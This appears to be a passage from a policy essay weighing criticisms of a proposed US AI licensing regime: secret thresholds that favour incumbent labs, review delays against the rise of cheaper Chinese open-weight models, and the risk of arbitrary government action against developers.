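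Critics of licensing often object that it would protect the companies that already have a licence. The secrecy of the current framework makes this problem worse. *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, in The Morning Dispatch, reports that only participants such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia can see it. A start-up can't design a model to stay below a threshold it isn't allowed to know, or tell its investors how long a review will take. Publishing the threshold would remove much of this disadvantage, though a large company would still find it easier to pay for the lawyers and tests.

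Critics also worry about speed. An article in Lawfare argues that trying to preserve America's lead by restricting technology may have helped Chinese developers catch up. It reports that Chinese models with downloadable weights grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Those models are also much cheaper, so their growth is weak evidence of what a short review would do. A long review would be a problem. A 90-day review of GPT-6 Astra starting on its release date, September 3, would have ended on December 2, after OpenAI had released the model's successor.

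The risk of arbitrary use is the hardest to dismiss because of the summer's events. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the action against Anthropic while his department was fighting the company in court. The James Madison Institute warns that officials who start by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons could later ask a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. The institute would rely on the voluntary testing that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does. Those tests can reveal a danger before a launch, but they don't settle who may act on it if the developer disagrees. In June the administration filled that gap with export controls. A president who wanted to punish a company could do the same again, and a new licensing law would protect developers from this only if it also limited the older powers.
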